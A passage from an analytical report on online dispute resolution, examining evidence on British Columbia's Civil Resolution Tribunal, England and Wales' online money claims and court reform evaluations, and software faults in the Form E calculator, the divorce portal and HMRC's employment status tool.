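| All | 35,146 | 8,806 | 25 |

The gap seems more likely to reflect what users intended than how many problems the Solution Explorer solved. People with an old injury claim may have already decided to file before they opened it, while many people with a grievance about their cooperative may have only been looking around. If the gap measured problems solved, the software would be excellent at settling quarrels in cooperatives and poor at settling injury claims. The overall ratio of applications to explorations has also risen. By the end of 2017 there had been about 3,300 applications and 23,700 explorations, or 14 per 100, according to The Legal Education Foundation. By the tribunal's logic, the rise since then would mean that the software has become worse at resolving disputes, but a change in who uses it would explain the rise just as well.

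The tribunal also counts uses rather than people. Everyone must use the Solution Explorer before applying, so it could count Ruth twice, once when she got her letter and again when she came back to apply. If every user ran it twice, the 35,146 explorations would represent 17,573 people, half of whom would have applied.

Those who left for good may have been paid, learned that they had no case, found that the tribunal doesn't cover their problem, or given up. Learning that a claim is hopeless is a good result, since it saves the fee and months of waiting. The tribunal can't tell which of these happened because it doesn't know who the users are. Anonymity is worth keeping because it lets people look up their position without committing to anything. But the software could ask users whether they would accept one email a month later about what happened. The tribunal would learn more about the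 gap from a few hundred replies than from the nearly 300,000 explorations it has counted since 2016.

The best independent evidence on the Solution Explorer is a survey by Sykes, Dickson and colleagues (2020), reported in *Civil Revolution*. In the summer and autumn of 2019, they questioned people who had used the tribunal for condominium disputes or small claims. Of 49 Solution Explorer users, 37 found it at least a little effective and 12 found it no help at all, according to Jeagal's summary in *Survey finds British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal improves access to justice*.

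"At least a little" is a low bar, since about 21 of the 49 respondents said the information they got didn't help with their problem, and at least nine of them must have been among the 37 who found the software somewhat effective. About 13 had a problem it didn't cover. Twenty had another person's help using it, which is a lot for software meant for people on their own. Of the 49, 45 had gone on to dispute resolution, so the survey reached hardly anyone who used the Solution Explorer and left.

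### What user testing has changed

*Justice in the After Times*, from the Canadian Bar Association's British Columbia branch, reports that the tribunal worked with community legal advocates and their clients from the beginning. Advocates still test new tools before release. Users can rate each information page out of five stars or press a "not helpful" button. Darin Thompson, a government lawyer who helped develop the tribunal, called these ratings a "treasure-trove".

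Accounts of the testing describe the method much more clearly than the changes that resulted. The most specific examples come from Thompson's demonstration for the Legal Education Foundation. One screen asked whether the buyer had "started bankruptcy proceedings". A seller is unlikely to know, and might think the question was about the buyer trying to make the seller bankrupt. Thompson accepted that the question could be clearer. Another screen summarised the claim under the heading "issues", which meant the points in dispute, but users could take it as a warning that they had made a mistake. Thompson promised that the team would review the wording. The published walk-through doesn't include a corrected version of either screen.

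The star ratings probably wouldn't have caught either fault, because people who misread a question often don't notice, as with "costs" in Ontario.

*Testing the Promise of Access to Justice through Online Courts* (Toy-Cronin, Irvine and colleagues, 2018) raises a deeper objection, that the tribunal's usability tests and satisfaction surveys reveal very little about whether people describe their disputes accurately and completely. A case manager can fix a muddled claim later, but that takes expensive staff time, and the case manager may no longer look neutral if most of the fixes are for one side. Some errors also do harm before anyone fixes them. If Ruth also names the buyer's brother because he drove the van, he has to defend himself and might pay to end the case.

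Toy-Cronin and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this. A research assistant plays someone who lent money to a relative and wasn't repaid. Lay participants and experienced litigators each interview the assistant, read the texts and bank documents, and file a claim in a mock portal modelled on British Columbia's. Because the researchers wrote the dispute, they know what a complete claim should contain. Other operators could use this method to test the whole process, from hearing a messy story to finishing a claim.

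### How disputes end

The tribunal reports that the share of claims "resolved by consent or withdrawn" rose from 33% in 2018/19 to 54% in 2024/25, and presents this as progress towards settling disputes by agreement. But the category includes both claims withdrawn because the person reached a deal and claims withdrawn because the person got tired of waiting.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal counts withdrawals and agreements separately in its monthly statistics. In July 2026 it closed 848 disputes. Parties withdrew 378 of them, and the tribunal recorded only 48 as resolved by agreement. Many of the withdrawals must have followed a private deal, as the tribunal points out. But applicants can also withdraw and get their fee back when staff tell them that their claim is outside the tribunal's powers. The true settlement rate that month could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 50%. The tribunal could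 narrow this range by asking people who withdraw to give a reason.

For small claims, the largest group, the latest month looks different from the last annual report in one important respect.

| How small claims closed | Year to March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or resolved by agreement | 2,196 (47%) | 254 (46%) |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,044 (22%) | 190 (35%) |
| Final decision | 1,081 (23%) | 104 (19%) |
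| Tribunal refused the claim | 394 (8%) | None listed |

In its annual report, the tribunal notes that the rate of default and non-compliance decisions in small claims had fallen from 39% in 2018/19 to 22%. In July 2026, the rate was 35%. Staff may have cleared a batch of defaults that month, and the monthly figures may count some refusals under another heading. But if the rate is still near 35% in the next annual report, most of the improvement will have been lost.

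The default figures for 2018/19 also cast doubt on an early claim that negotiation or mediation resolved as many as 85% of small claims. The Legal Education Foundation inferred this in late 2017 because only about 15% had gone as far as a decision by a member. But the tribunal had been hearing small claims for only six months, so many were still open, and the 2018/19 figures suggest that a large share of the others ended because nobody answered.

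Default decisions at the tribunal are easier to cancel than they used to be. In 2024/25 the tribunal granted 73 of the 83 requests it ruled on to cancel a default or non-compliance decision, compared with 158 of 368 from April 2019 to March 2022. It generally grants a request because the person never received notice of the dispute, a problem American courts also struggle with. Only people who find out about a decision can ask to cancel it, so 73 is a minimum for the number of decisions made without the person receiving notice.

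### Two years for a contested claim

The average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 208 the next year and 277 in 2024/25, when the median was 217. Claims about intimate images took 58 days on average because the tribunal prioritizes them, while condominium disputes took 352.

These averages understate the wait for someone who needs a final decision, because they include claims that people withdrew early. In *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*, the tribunal's chair, Shelley Lopez, estimated in 2026 that a typical small claim takes about two years to reach a final decision. About six months of that is the wait for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything. If Ruth applied in June 2026, she could get her decision in the summer of 2028.

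The number of open small claims grew from 1,392 in March 2022 to 6,735 at the end of July 2026. At July's pace, the tribunal would need a year to clear them even if nobody filed another. Lopez blames funding, which hasn't kept pace with a 66% rise in new claims since 2022. A strike in the autumn of 2025 also contributed, and the tribunal closed about 55% fewer cases than normal that October.

Applications are waiting at the steps that people handle. The Solution Explorer can take a thousand more users at almost no cost, but staff must check every extra application, and many also need a case manager or tribunal member. A good online entry point can therefore make the wait longer if the government doesn't fund the people needed to handle the extra applications.

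### What the tribunal's surveys leave out

The tribunal surveys participants every month and reports strong satisfaction. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2025) for June had 31 responses, and its *Participant Survey* (2026) for May had 50. By August the number was down to 28. If 50% of 31 respondents give a particular answer, the figure among all participants could easily be 33% or 67%, so month-to-month changes mean almost nothing.

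The annual totals are more useful, with 487 responses in 2024/25.

| Answer | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tribunal handled the dispute in a timely manner | 67% | 60% | 51% |
| It treated the person fairly throughout | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| The person would recommend it | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| The process was easy to understand, or neither easy nor difficult | 82% | 86% | 84% |

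The fall in the timeliness score is believable because it matches the recorded delays. The figure in the last row is less impressive than it looks because it includes people who found the process "neither easy nor difficult" as well as those who found it easy.

Those 487 people were about 4% of the roughly 11,000 people the tribunal invited to take the survey. Of those who took part, 71% were applicants and only 20% were respondents, although every contested dispute has a respondent. Around seven in ten had a degree or college diploma, and 94% mostly spoke English at home. The survey excluded intimate image claims and didn't reach people who stopped after the Solution Explorer.

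The tribunal sent survey invitations to people who withdrew, settled or lost by default, and to people whose cases staff were preparing for a final decision. That last group answered before knowing whether they had won, so the result couldn't influence their answers, but the fairness score also can't measure how fair they found the final decisions.

Results affect people's opinions of the tribunal. In the 2019 survey, all 13 people who had also used the province's courts preferred the tribunal. The most common reason, which about eight of them gave, was that they liked the outcome.

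### Neutrality, expertise and the advantage of organisations

Sykes and colleagues concluded that the tribunal had, on balance, improved access to justice, and some respondents had no other realistic way to pursue their claim. They warned that their survey of 49 people can't represent users in general. Almost a third of respondents found the system difficult and confusing. Some doubted that the tribunal was neutral, or that its members knew enough, and resented having to use it instead of a court.

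A few facts bear on these doubts without settling them. Members have law degrees and a legal duty to be impartial. But the provincial government appoints them for renewable terms of up to five years and sets the tribunal's budget, which could give a suspicious user a reason to doubt their independence. A person who loses without ever speaking to the decision-maker may also find it harder to believe that anyone listened. In December 2017 the tribunal's chair said that no party had yet asked for an oral hearing, and took this as a sign that people were content without one. Perhaps they were, but some may not have known that they could ask.

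The province's Supreme Court has since addressed that problem. In a 2024 case, the main question was whether the president of a strata council had approved alterations to a condominium unit. The tribunal decided from written evidence that the alterations were unauthorised. The court sent the case back. It held that when the law makes people represent themselves, the tribunal has to consider whether a fair result needs an oral hearing, even if nobody requests one.

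Another 2024 ruling limited this duty. A contractor complained that a homeowner had refused to let his expert inspect a ceiling. The tribunal could have ordered an inspection, but the contractor never asked for one, as a lawyer would probably have known to do. The court held that the tribunal didn't have to order one on its own initiative.

Few of the tribunal's decisions are challenged in court. In 2024/25, it made 1,598 final decisions, and people filed 33 applications for judicial review. This doesn't prove that the decisions are good, since few people would go to the Supreme Court over a claim worth less than $5,000.

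Critics have also argued that organisations beat individuals at the tribunal. Its early condominium decisions seemed to suggest this, even though HiiL traces the tribunal's origins to dissatisfied condominium owners. The argument seems plausible because a strata corporation may have a professional manager and a file of past disputes, while an owner is usually there for the first time, like the borrowers facing payday lenders in Utah.

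The tribunal's main safeguard against this is its limit on lawyers, which it has applied to organisations. Canadian Lawyer's *Resolving disputes online* describes a condominium case in which the tribunal refused to let a strata corporation use the lawyer its insurer had appointed, although the corporation had paid for that cover. However, the limit doesn't remove the advantage of a manager's experience. Sykes and colleagues suggested allowing legal clinics and volunteer lawyers to represent people, which would help individuals more directly.

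Later data don't settle the matter, because the tribunal's statistics break down results by type of claim, not by who won. Its annual report summarises three court rulings on condominium cases. At the tribunal, the strata corporation had won two of these cases and the owners had won the third, but the Court of Appeal reversed the owners' win. Three hand-picked cases can't settle the matter either, and in the two that the corporation won at the tribunal, the owner was a company, not an individual.

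Anyone could count how often owners and strata corporations win, since the tribunal publishes nearly all its final decisions. The count would have to separate cases that owners brought from cases that strata corporations brought. Whoever brings a claim has to prove it, so if owners bring most claims, they could lose more often even if the tribunal is neutral. The count would also miss most disputes, because only 261 of the 751 condominium cases that closed in 2024/25 ended in a final decision. It would leave out, for example, an owner who gave in to an experienced manager during negotiation.

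## Guided online claims in England and Wales

England and Wales kept small claims in the courts and put the procedure online, whereas British Columbia moved them to a new tribunal. The English and Welsh service, Online Civil Money Claims, has had a more thorough evaluation than the Canadian tribunal, with case records, a large survey and interviews. The evaluators found that cases got faster, but they had no comparable data on paper claims, so they could not show how much of the change came from the service.

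### The court reform programme

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) ran a £1.3 billion reform programme from 2016 to March 2025. The programme put divorce, probate, benefit appeals and other procedures online, while keeping a paper route for the public. *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report* (Pilling, Hepner and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans as too optimistic from the start. The programme shrank from over 50 projects to 40. HMCTS counted the money claims service as delivered in 2025, two years later than forecast, but many services it counted as delivered still lacked some planned features.

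HMCTS also didn't work out early enough what data it would need, which limited later comparisons between the old and new systems. The charity Transform Justice complained that HMCTS had often launched a digital service before gathering any baseline data. Ministry of Justice researchers Pilling and colleagues quote the complaint and advise future programmes to plan their data first.

### An unpaid bill for plastering

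In a hypothetical case, a plasterer called Marek does £900 of work for a homeowner called Helen, who refuses to pay because the plaster has cracked. Neither has a lawyer. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation Supplementary Report* (2025), by the research firms Frontier Economics and IFF Research, describes the service they would use.

Marek finds the form on GOV.UK, enters the sum and says what evidence he can provide. He also writes a timeline of what happened, a step some users found slow. He pays a court fee, and Helen receives the claim and can answer it online.

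| What Helen does | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Marek can ask for a default judgment |
| Reaches a deal with Marek | They settle online without anyone else's help |
| Disputes the bill | They may get free mediation by phone, and a judge decides if that fails |
| Claims money from Marek for repairs | The case leaves the online system |

Some defendants who wanted to make a counterclaim started a new claim by mistake and paid a fee they couldn't get back. Staff then had to run the original claim and the new one as separate cases until they reached a court. HMCTS staff blamed these input errors on the website's instructions, and one asked, "How would you know that it's wrong?"

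The service offers much less legal guidance than British Columbia's Solution Explorer. It takes people through the procedure, but none of the features the evaluators list assesses whether Marek has a good claim or whether the cracks give Helen a defence. Some users wanted more links explaining legal terms. At the time, the service also excluded tenancy deposit claims.

If Marek's case needed a hearing, it moved to paper and an older computer system. Some users didn't realise this and kept logging in to ask for a judgment. In April 2024, HMCTS was piloting a version that covered the whole process, and Pilling and colleagues now describe the service as fully digital. Nearly all the evidence below comes from the earlier, partial version.

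### Judging a contribution without a control group

The evaluators had records of 336,570 claims made between August 2017 and October 2022. They dropped the unreliable early records and the cases with lawyers, which left 206,763. They also used a survey of 1,067 public users and interviews with 16 of them. They had no figures for people who claimed on paper or through Money Claims Online, an older website that was still running.

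They therefore used contribution analysis, which asks whether a programme plausibly helped to cause a change. The evaluator first writes down how the programme should work, for example that the software emails a judge's order immediately, so the parties get it sooner and the case ends sooner. The evaluator then checks whether each step happened, lists other possible causes of the result, and weighs them against the programme. If the steps happened and the other explanations look weak, the programme probably contributed.

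The method is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it requires the evaluator to look for other causes. But it can't measure the size of an effect, and it works only if the evaluator thinks of the right alternative causes.

| Claimed effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or another explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is easier to use, so more people get access to justice | Use rose modestly, and most people found it easy to start | Users had more trouble later on, and the public was getting more confident online anyway | Mixed evidence of a modest contribution |
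| Digital processing makes cases faster | Times fell for every kind of case measured | HMCTS had hired more staff, and the share of cases settled by mediation didn't rise | Mixed evidence of a moderate contribution |

In the evaluation's conclusions, the second contribution is "modest" rather than "moderate". The difference hardly matters because neither word corresponds to a number of days.

### Did cases get faster?

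| How the case ended | Average for cases begun in January 2020 | Average for cases begun in April 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default judgment | 48 days | 33 days | 31% |
| Settled before judgment, without court mediation | 42 days | 25 days | 40% |
| Reached a first full hearing | 338 days | 147 days | 57% |

The fall in the wait for a hearing is the most impressive result but probably the least reliable. A case begun in January 2020 was waiting for its hearing when pandemic restrictions started that March, so the starting figure is likely to be unusually high. The evaluators mention the pandemic when discussing a peak in default times, but don't list it among the alternative explanations for faster cases.

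The end figure is probably too low. The last claim in the data dates from 21 October 2022. If the ministry extracted the records around then, the longest wait they could include for a case begun in April was 203 days. Cases that took longer would not yet have had a hearing, so the average would leave them out. The evaluators warn about recent cases, but only those from May 2022 onwards.

Later data suggest that the wait for a hearing did fall, though by an unknown amount. Keeton, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *Probate, financial remedy, OCMC and SSCS data update*, extended the records to June 2024, by which time the cases from April 2022 had had two years to finish. They found that the wait had kept falling since mid-2021. The newer figures include represented people and scanned paper claims, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The extra staff and the recovery from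 the pandemic may explain much of the fall.

Faster default judgments don't show that defendants had a fair chance to respond, and the evaluation gives no response rate for them.

For some other services, the ministry could compare online cases with paper ones, and the online cases were usually faster. That can happen even if the software doesn't speed anything up. Suppose 1,000 people apply for probate on paper. The 800 simple applications take 10 weeks each and the 200 complicated ones take 30, for an average of 14. If all the simple ones move online and take as long as before, the online average is 10 weeks and the paper average rises to 30. The online service then looks three times as fast as the paper one, and the paper service seems to have slowed down.

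Something similar happened in probate, where the most complex cases have to stay on paper. Pilling and colleagues accept that digital services may appear faster because they handle simpler cases, and note that HMCTS has no standard way to identify a complex case.

Improvements can also reverse. The 2026 report's "strong evidence" that cases got shorter includes a 44% fall in the time taken by lawyers' probate applications. But Keeton and colleagues had already found that since early 2023 these applications had taken longer than before the reform.

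### Use, satisfaction and mistakes

The evaluators analysed about 198,000 money claims by people without lawyers over the three years to September 2022, or roughly 16,500 a quarter. The number of claims was stable from 2022 onwards. The share of divorce applications that people without lawyers made online rose from 3% in the spring of 2019 to 95% three years later.

Many people who could have used the new money claims service chose another route. An internal HMCTS analysis found that about 30% of the claims made on paper or through the older website in the second half of 2021 were potentially eligible for the new service. Elsewhere, the evaluators describe this as 30% of eligible claims going through other routes, which is a different figure. One obvious attraction of the older website was that claimants could use it to enforce a judgment, which they couldn't do through the new one.

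Those who did use the new service mostly liked it.

| Survey answer | Share of public users |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with the service overall | 71% |
| Thought HMCTS processed the case fairly | 73% |
| Thought the time taken was reasonable | 66% |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 66% |
| Found it easy to keep track of the case | 69% |
| Would use the service again | 79% |

In the survey, 84% of people who won at least part of their case were satisfied with the outcome, compared with 34% of those who lost. The survey covered only cases that had started online, and most respondents were claimants, who generally found each stage easier than defendants did.

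Nine per cent of users said they had withdrawn or given up. Over half of them had decided the case wasn't worth the cost or effort, 16% said it was taking too long, and 12% found the service too complex.

Only 11% of public users said they had made a mistake or left something out. The evaluators use this as evidence that the service reduces errors, but some users, like the Ontario students, may not have noticed their mistakes. Among legal professionals using a separate platform for the same kind of claim, 60% said they had made errors. Lawyers handle many more cases and their platform had its own faults, which may partly explain the higher figure, but they are also better at recognising a mistake. Judges thought errors had become more common and harder to fix since the reform.

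HMCTS (2023) defines access to justice as access to the legal system, an effective hearing, a decision in accordance with law, and a remedy. The money claims data cover access to the system reasonably well and give some idea of how long people wait for a hearing. But nobody checked a sample of decisions against the law, and the evaluation doesn't show how many successful claimants got their money.

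### Mediation as the default

Under the original rules, Marek and Helen would both have had to ask for mediation before HMCTS arranged it. In May 2021, the service started referring people to mediation automatically unless one side opted out. The landing page for *HMCTS opt out mediation evaluation* (2023) describes the mediation as a free one-hour telephone appointment.

Making mediation the default can greatly increase referrals without making anyone more willing to settle. Suppose there are 100 disputes, and each person has a 50% chance of asking for mediation, regardless of what the other side does. Both will ask in 25 of the disputes. If mediation becomes the default and only one person in five opts out, referrals rise to 64. But the additional 39 disputes all include at least one person who wouldn't have asked for mediation. If half of the original 25 settle and few of the others do,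 the number of settlements hardly changes.

Making mediation the default sent more cases to mediation but did not noticeably increase the share that settled there. After the change, the share of cases referred to mediation rose and stayed above 15% for about a year. The share of all cases that settled through mediation was between 4% and 6% both before and after the change, and Keeton and colleagues found the same range up to June 2024.

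The test didn't isolate the effect of a single change, because HMCTS had also raised the maximum claim eligible for mediation, which was originally £300. Some people agreed to mediation and heard nothing more, and others got a mediator who hadn't seen the file. Only 49% of users remembered being offered mediation. A better-run service might have settled more of the extra cases.

HMCTS research found that failed mediation can still narrow the dispute. But it takes time, and some people may go through it only because they didn't know they could refuse. The evaluation suggests this might be true of claimants whose main language isn't English or Welsh. These claimants settled through mediation slightly less often than others (5.5% of cases compared with 6.4%) and waited ten days longer for a hearing.

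The evaluators offer a similar explanation for ethnic minority claimants, who waited 28 days longer than white claimants. That explanation is less convincing here because the two groups had almost the same referral rates (21% and 20%). HMCTS thinks regional differences may account for some of the gap.

In May 2024, the courts went further and began a two-year pilot that made the appointment compulsory for most small money claims.

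### Eight claims about the whole programme

Pilling and colleagues combined the evaluations of several services to assess whether digital reform had produced eight intended effects. They used process tracing, which breaks each effect into smaller hypotheses and tests them. This method is stricter than contribution analysis about what each piece of evidence can prove. A true hypothesis has to pass a "hoop" test. For instance, a website can't have made claiming easier if nobody managed to use it. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly confirms a hypothesis, but failing one doesn't rule it out.

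| Intended effect | Support | Support for other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People can do more for themselves with less effort | Strong for the public, mixed for professionals | Limited |
| Cases move faster | Moderate | Moderate |
| More routes give wider access to justice | Moderate for the public, limited for professionals | Limited |
| People see the system as just, accessible and proportionate | Moderate | Moderate |
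| Users have better and more consistent experiences | Moderate | Moderate |
| The courts have a more flexible infrastructure | Moderate | Limited |
| Judges' time goes to its best use | Limited | Limited |
| The new routes leave nobody behind | Moderate | Limited |

The rating for judges' time is the most clearly negative. Judges said the new systems had left them with more administrative work, including tasks that junior staff used to do.

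In the report, "moderate" support can mean only that the evidence can't rule a hypothesis out. Each effect also receives the most common rating among its hypotheses, so its overall rating may not reflect one important failure. For example, the claim that nobody was left behind received a moderate rating even though the evidence didn't support the hypothesis that the services avoid creating or worsening disadvantage for particular groups.

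In their summary, Pilling and colleagues report "strong evidence" that reform has given the public a just, proportionate and accessible system. But only one of the eight effects received a strong rating, and the evidence for it is mostly that people found it easy to start a case and were satisfied with the service. The other ratings support the more cautious conclusion that most people who get online find the services convenient and that cases often became faster, for several reasons.

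### People who need help to get online

Many people run into difficulty before they reach a court website. In a 2023 survey of 10,323 adults in England and Wales, 46% had never heard of the online options for courts and tribunals. Three quarters of those with a legal problem didn't at first recognise it as a legal one. Interviews with 120 vulnerable adults found that many were afraid of going to court or expected it to cost too much, and that official information often confused them.

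Differences between online and paper users also affect how far the satisfaction figures apply to everyone. Pilling and colleagues report what share of probate applicants and what share of benefit appellants used the online route between January 2024 and March 2025.

| Group | Probate, online | Benefit appeals, online |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 to 54 | 90% | 82% |
| Aged 85 or over | 77% | 72% |
| Main language English or Welsh | 87% | 91% |
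| Another main language | 80% | 90% |
| Not disabled | 87% | No data |
| Disability limits activities a lot | 81% | No data |

Most of these data come from a voluntary questionnaire. Some of the gaps may reflect the type of case, since people with property abroad, for example, may have to apply on paper. There are no equivalent figures for money claims, because the evaluators couldn't see who claimed by other routes.

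About a quarter of public users of the money claims service mainly used a phone, which can make it harder to read and upload documents. The share was 40% among people with incomes under £14,000.

HMCTS has offered help with its online services since 2017, when it began a pilot at local centres. According to Good Things Foundation's *HMCTS Digital Support Phase 4 Addendum Report* (2021), updated guidelines also let the centres give support by phone or through online software during the pilot's third phase, which ran from July 2019 to August 2020. Among users of the current version, the National Digital Support Service, 80% said it made the online process easier. Without it, 18% said they wouldn't have submitted the form at all, and a further 19% said they could only have applied on paper.

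Only 2% of people with money claims used this help, while 34% wanted it but didn't get it, often because they didn't know it existed. Unmet need was higher among defendants (40%) than claimants (32%), and reached 52% among people who said they had made mistakes. The survey covered only people whose cases had started online, so the true need is probably greater.

The support service is supposed to help only with technology, but two thirds of its users asked how to put their case across and about half wanted advice on its content. Staff sometimes gave such advice, and some of it was wrong. People with good digital skills were just as likely to ask for digital help as those without, which suggests that confidence with computers doesn't remove the fear of getting a legal form wrong. Some people preferred paper because they could show the finished form to somebody before sending it. An online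 service could offer much the same reassurance by letting users print or share a draft.

### The Official Injury Claim portal

People may still use lawyers even when a portal is designed to work without them. Official Injury Claim, a portal for people with minor injuries from road accidents in England and Wales, opened in May 2021. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an insurance industry body, runs it. The injured person describes the accident online, and the other driver's insurer accepts or denies responsibility. A medical report then estimates how long the injury will last. For whiplash, a fixed tariff sets the compensation, based mainly on this estimate.

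Claimants generally can't recover a lawyer's fees from the insurer, a rule meant to encourage people to claim alone. But only around one claimant in ten has claimed alone, and the rest have used a lawyer or another professional representative.

Simply comparing the settlements of represented and unrepresented claimants would be misleading. People with longer-lasting injuries may be more likely to hire a lawyer, and they receive more under the tariff whether or not the lawyer adds anything. They may also take longer to settle, because settling before the extent of the injury is clear can leave them with too little. A fair comparison would match people whose injuries lasted equally long, and look separately at those who also had injuries outside the tariff, where there is more to negotiate. It should also subtract the lawyer's fee, since a represented claimant could win a larger settlement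 and still keep less money than an unrepresented one.

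## Finding faults in the rules

A court website can be quick and popular even though its software applies the law incorrectly for everyone in the same position. Two official systems in England and Wales made such errors for months or years. Ministers and judges had to explain the errors publicly, so the counts of affected cases are unusually good. A tester could have found either fault in an afternoon, but both lasted until somebody happened to notice an odd result.

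### A calculator that ignored debts

Divorcing couples in England and Wales each set out their finances on Form E when dividing their money. HMCTS published a version with an automatic calculator, which should have subtracted what the person owed from what they owned and put the result in a summary table. According to the law firm Stephens Scown, the calculator never subtracted the section for liabilities and capital gains tax, so people with debts looked richer than they were.

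Suppose a wife, Priya, has £300,000 in savings and £80,000 of debts, and her husband has £200,000 and no debts. Together they are worth £420,000, so in an equal split she pays him £10,000 and each has £210,000. The faulty form doesn't subtract her debts, so it shows her with £300,000 and the couple with £500,000. If they rely on it, she pays him £50,000, which leaves her with £170,000 and him with £250,000.

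The Ministry of Justice learned of the fault from an outside adviser, Nicola Matheson-Durrant. She began noticing strange totals in 2015 and at first suspected her own computer or her clients', according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer. The ministry heard about the problem on 10 December and put a corrected form online four days later.

After an investigation, the courts minister, Vara (2016), told Parliament in *Family Justice* that the faulty formula had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to December 2015. Vara didn't explain why it disappeared and came back, but somebody may have reused an old copy of the file.

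HMCTS staff checked all 36,527 cases that contained a Form E from those periods and found a wrong total in 3,638 of them, or 10%. Of these, 1,403 were still live, so staff could warn the court before it made a final order. The other 2,235 had closed, and HMCTS wrote to both sides, who could apply free of charge to change or cancel the order.

Nobody knows how many settlements were unfair as a result, but the number is probably much lower than 3,638. Couples and courts use the form early, and later evidence often replaces it. Lawyers also gave their clients some protection. Kim Beatson, a family lawyer, said in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015) that practitioners tended to avoid the ministry's version and would check the sums anyway. People without lawyers were presumably more likely to use the official form and trust its arithmetic.

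The ministry also advertised an email address for anyone worried about their case, and 51 people had written by 21 January 2016. They could account for at most 1.4% of the cases that staff found by searching the files. A single complaint had revealed the fault, but relying on complaints to find the people affected would have missed nearly all of them.

Related forms also needed checking. Family Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version* describes another fault, found in one such form after the calculator problems seemed to be over.

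### Seventy-nine divorces that began a day early

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one supposed advantage of moving divorce online was that people couldn't submit an application unless they met the criteria. One of these is that the law forbids an application until a full year has passed since the wedding, which in practice means a year and a day (McFarlane and Roberts, 2024, *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples*).

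Suppose a hypothetical couple married on 10 May 2021. The wedding day doesn't count, so the year runs from 11 May 2021 to the end of 10 May 2022, and the earliest date for an application is 11 May 2022.

| Date of application | Correct result | Portal's result, April to November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2022 | Reject | Reject |
| 10 May 2022, the first anniversary | Reject | Accept |
| 11 May 2022 | Accept | Accept |

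A programmer could cause this fault by writing "on or after the anniversary" instead of "after the anniversary". Only people who applied on the anniversary got the wrong result, and they had no reason to suspect it.

The fault started on 6 April 2022, when a new divorce law came into force. That November, a judge noticed a case that had begun a day early and told HMCTS, which repaired the software and dealt with that case but didn't look for others. After a legal adviser at the court found another in April 2024, HMCTS searched its records and found 96. The court had already made the final order in 79 of them.

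Those 17 months made the fault much harder to correct. Under the new law, a divorce normally takes at least 26 weeks from the day the court issues the application, so even a case from the first day of the fault couldn't have finished before 5 October 2022. Nearly all the cases must therefore have still been open when the judge reported the problem. HMCTS could have stopped them and asked the couples to apply again, as it later did with the unfinished ones. McFarlane and Roberts conclude that, with a proper search in November 2022, probably none or almost none of the 79 would have reached a final order.

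The people who reviewed the cases later missed the error too. A legal adviser looked at each case before certifying that the applicant was entitled to a divorce, and a judge then approved the cases in lists of several hundred, without time to consider each one. Perhaps the advisers assumed that the portal had already checked the date.

Four of the 96 cases got through after the repair. In each one, the applicant had typed the wrong wedding date, and staff corrected it without noticing that the correct date made the application premature. The software should have applied the one-year rule again whenever the date changed.

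By 2024 at least 11 of the people involved had remarried, and courts had made 17 final orders dividing couples' money. Under a 1990 ruling, *Butler v Butler*, a divorce that began too early was void, meaning it had never had any legal effect. Applying that ruling would have left 79 couples still married and made the later marriages void. The government therefore had to bring a High Court case and deliver papers to nearly all of the 158 people.

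McFarlane and Roberts declined to follow *Butler*. They reasoned that Parliament could not have intended such consequences for an application made one day early, so the divorces were voidable, meaning each stood unless a court set it aside. They gave the couples until the end of January 2025 to object and said they would confirm the remaining divorces.

### An employment test that often gives no answer

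For both of those faults, nobody disputed the correct answer. Judges often disagree, however, about whether a worker is employed or self-employed for tax purposes. The criteria come from court decisions, and a judge has to weigh them together. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, runs a tool for this question called Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST), which asks a hirer or worker about the job and gives one of three results.

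| Result | Share of 1,837,488 completed uses, November 2019 to August 2021 | Share of the 72 routes through the April 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, or outside the rules for contractors who work through a company | 52% | 7% |
| Employed, or inside those rules | 28% | 46% |
| Unable to determine | 20% | 47% |

The first column combines the totals in HMRC's *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) usage data*, and the second uses the law firm Bird & Bird's *Spot the Difference*, which counted the routes when HMRC published its decision rules. Only five routes lead to self-employment, but those five, or their equivalents in the earlier version, accounted for over half of all uses. The route count alone therefore makes the tool look far more tilted against self-employment than its results are, so an auditor who reads the rules also needs to know how many people take each route.

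HMRC explains that the tool gives an answer only when the facts make it certain, and that covering more cases would mean harder questions for everybody. This is a reasonable trade-off, because a rule-based system that always chose one side would present disputed law as settled. But 376,553 uses ended without an answer, and the hirers affected still had to decide how to tax the worker. Computer Weekly's *IR35* reports that the share of uses without an answer is still around 20%, while use of the tool has fallen by 73% since 2021–22.

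It is much less clear how often the tool is right when it does answer. Dave Chaplin, who runs the contractors' website ContractorCalculator (2020), argued that the result is often wrong and complained that HMRC hadn't released its test data. Chaplin has a commercial interest in the dispute, but HMRC's obvious reply would have been to publish the tests. HMRC does promise to stand by any result based on accurate information. This protects people whom the tool classes as self-employed from a later tax bill, but it doesn't help those wrongly classed as employed, who pay too much tax.

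A recent ruling suggests that some of the rules may be out of date. On 1 May 2026 a tax tribunal held that a worker can be self-employed even if the hirer controls the work and each side has obligations to the other. HMRC lost the £584,000 it was pursuing, according to CoComply's *What if HMRC’s CEST tool is unable to make an IR35 determination?*. CoComply, which sells compliance services, says the April 2025 update to CEST changed only the screens and left HMRC's pre-2022 view of the law in place. Even if CoComply is right, CEST might have returned "unable to determine" on the facts of this case, which wouldn't have been an error. HMRC also still had time to appeal.

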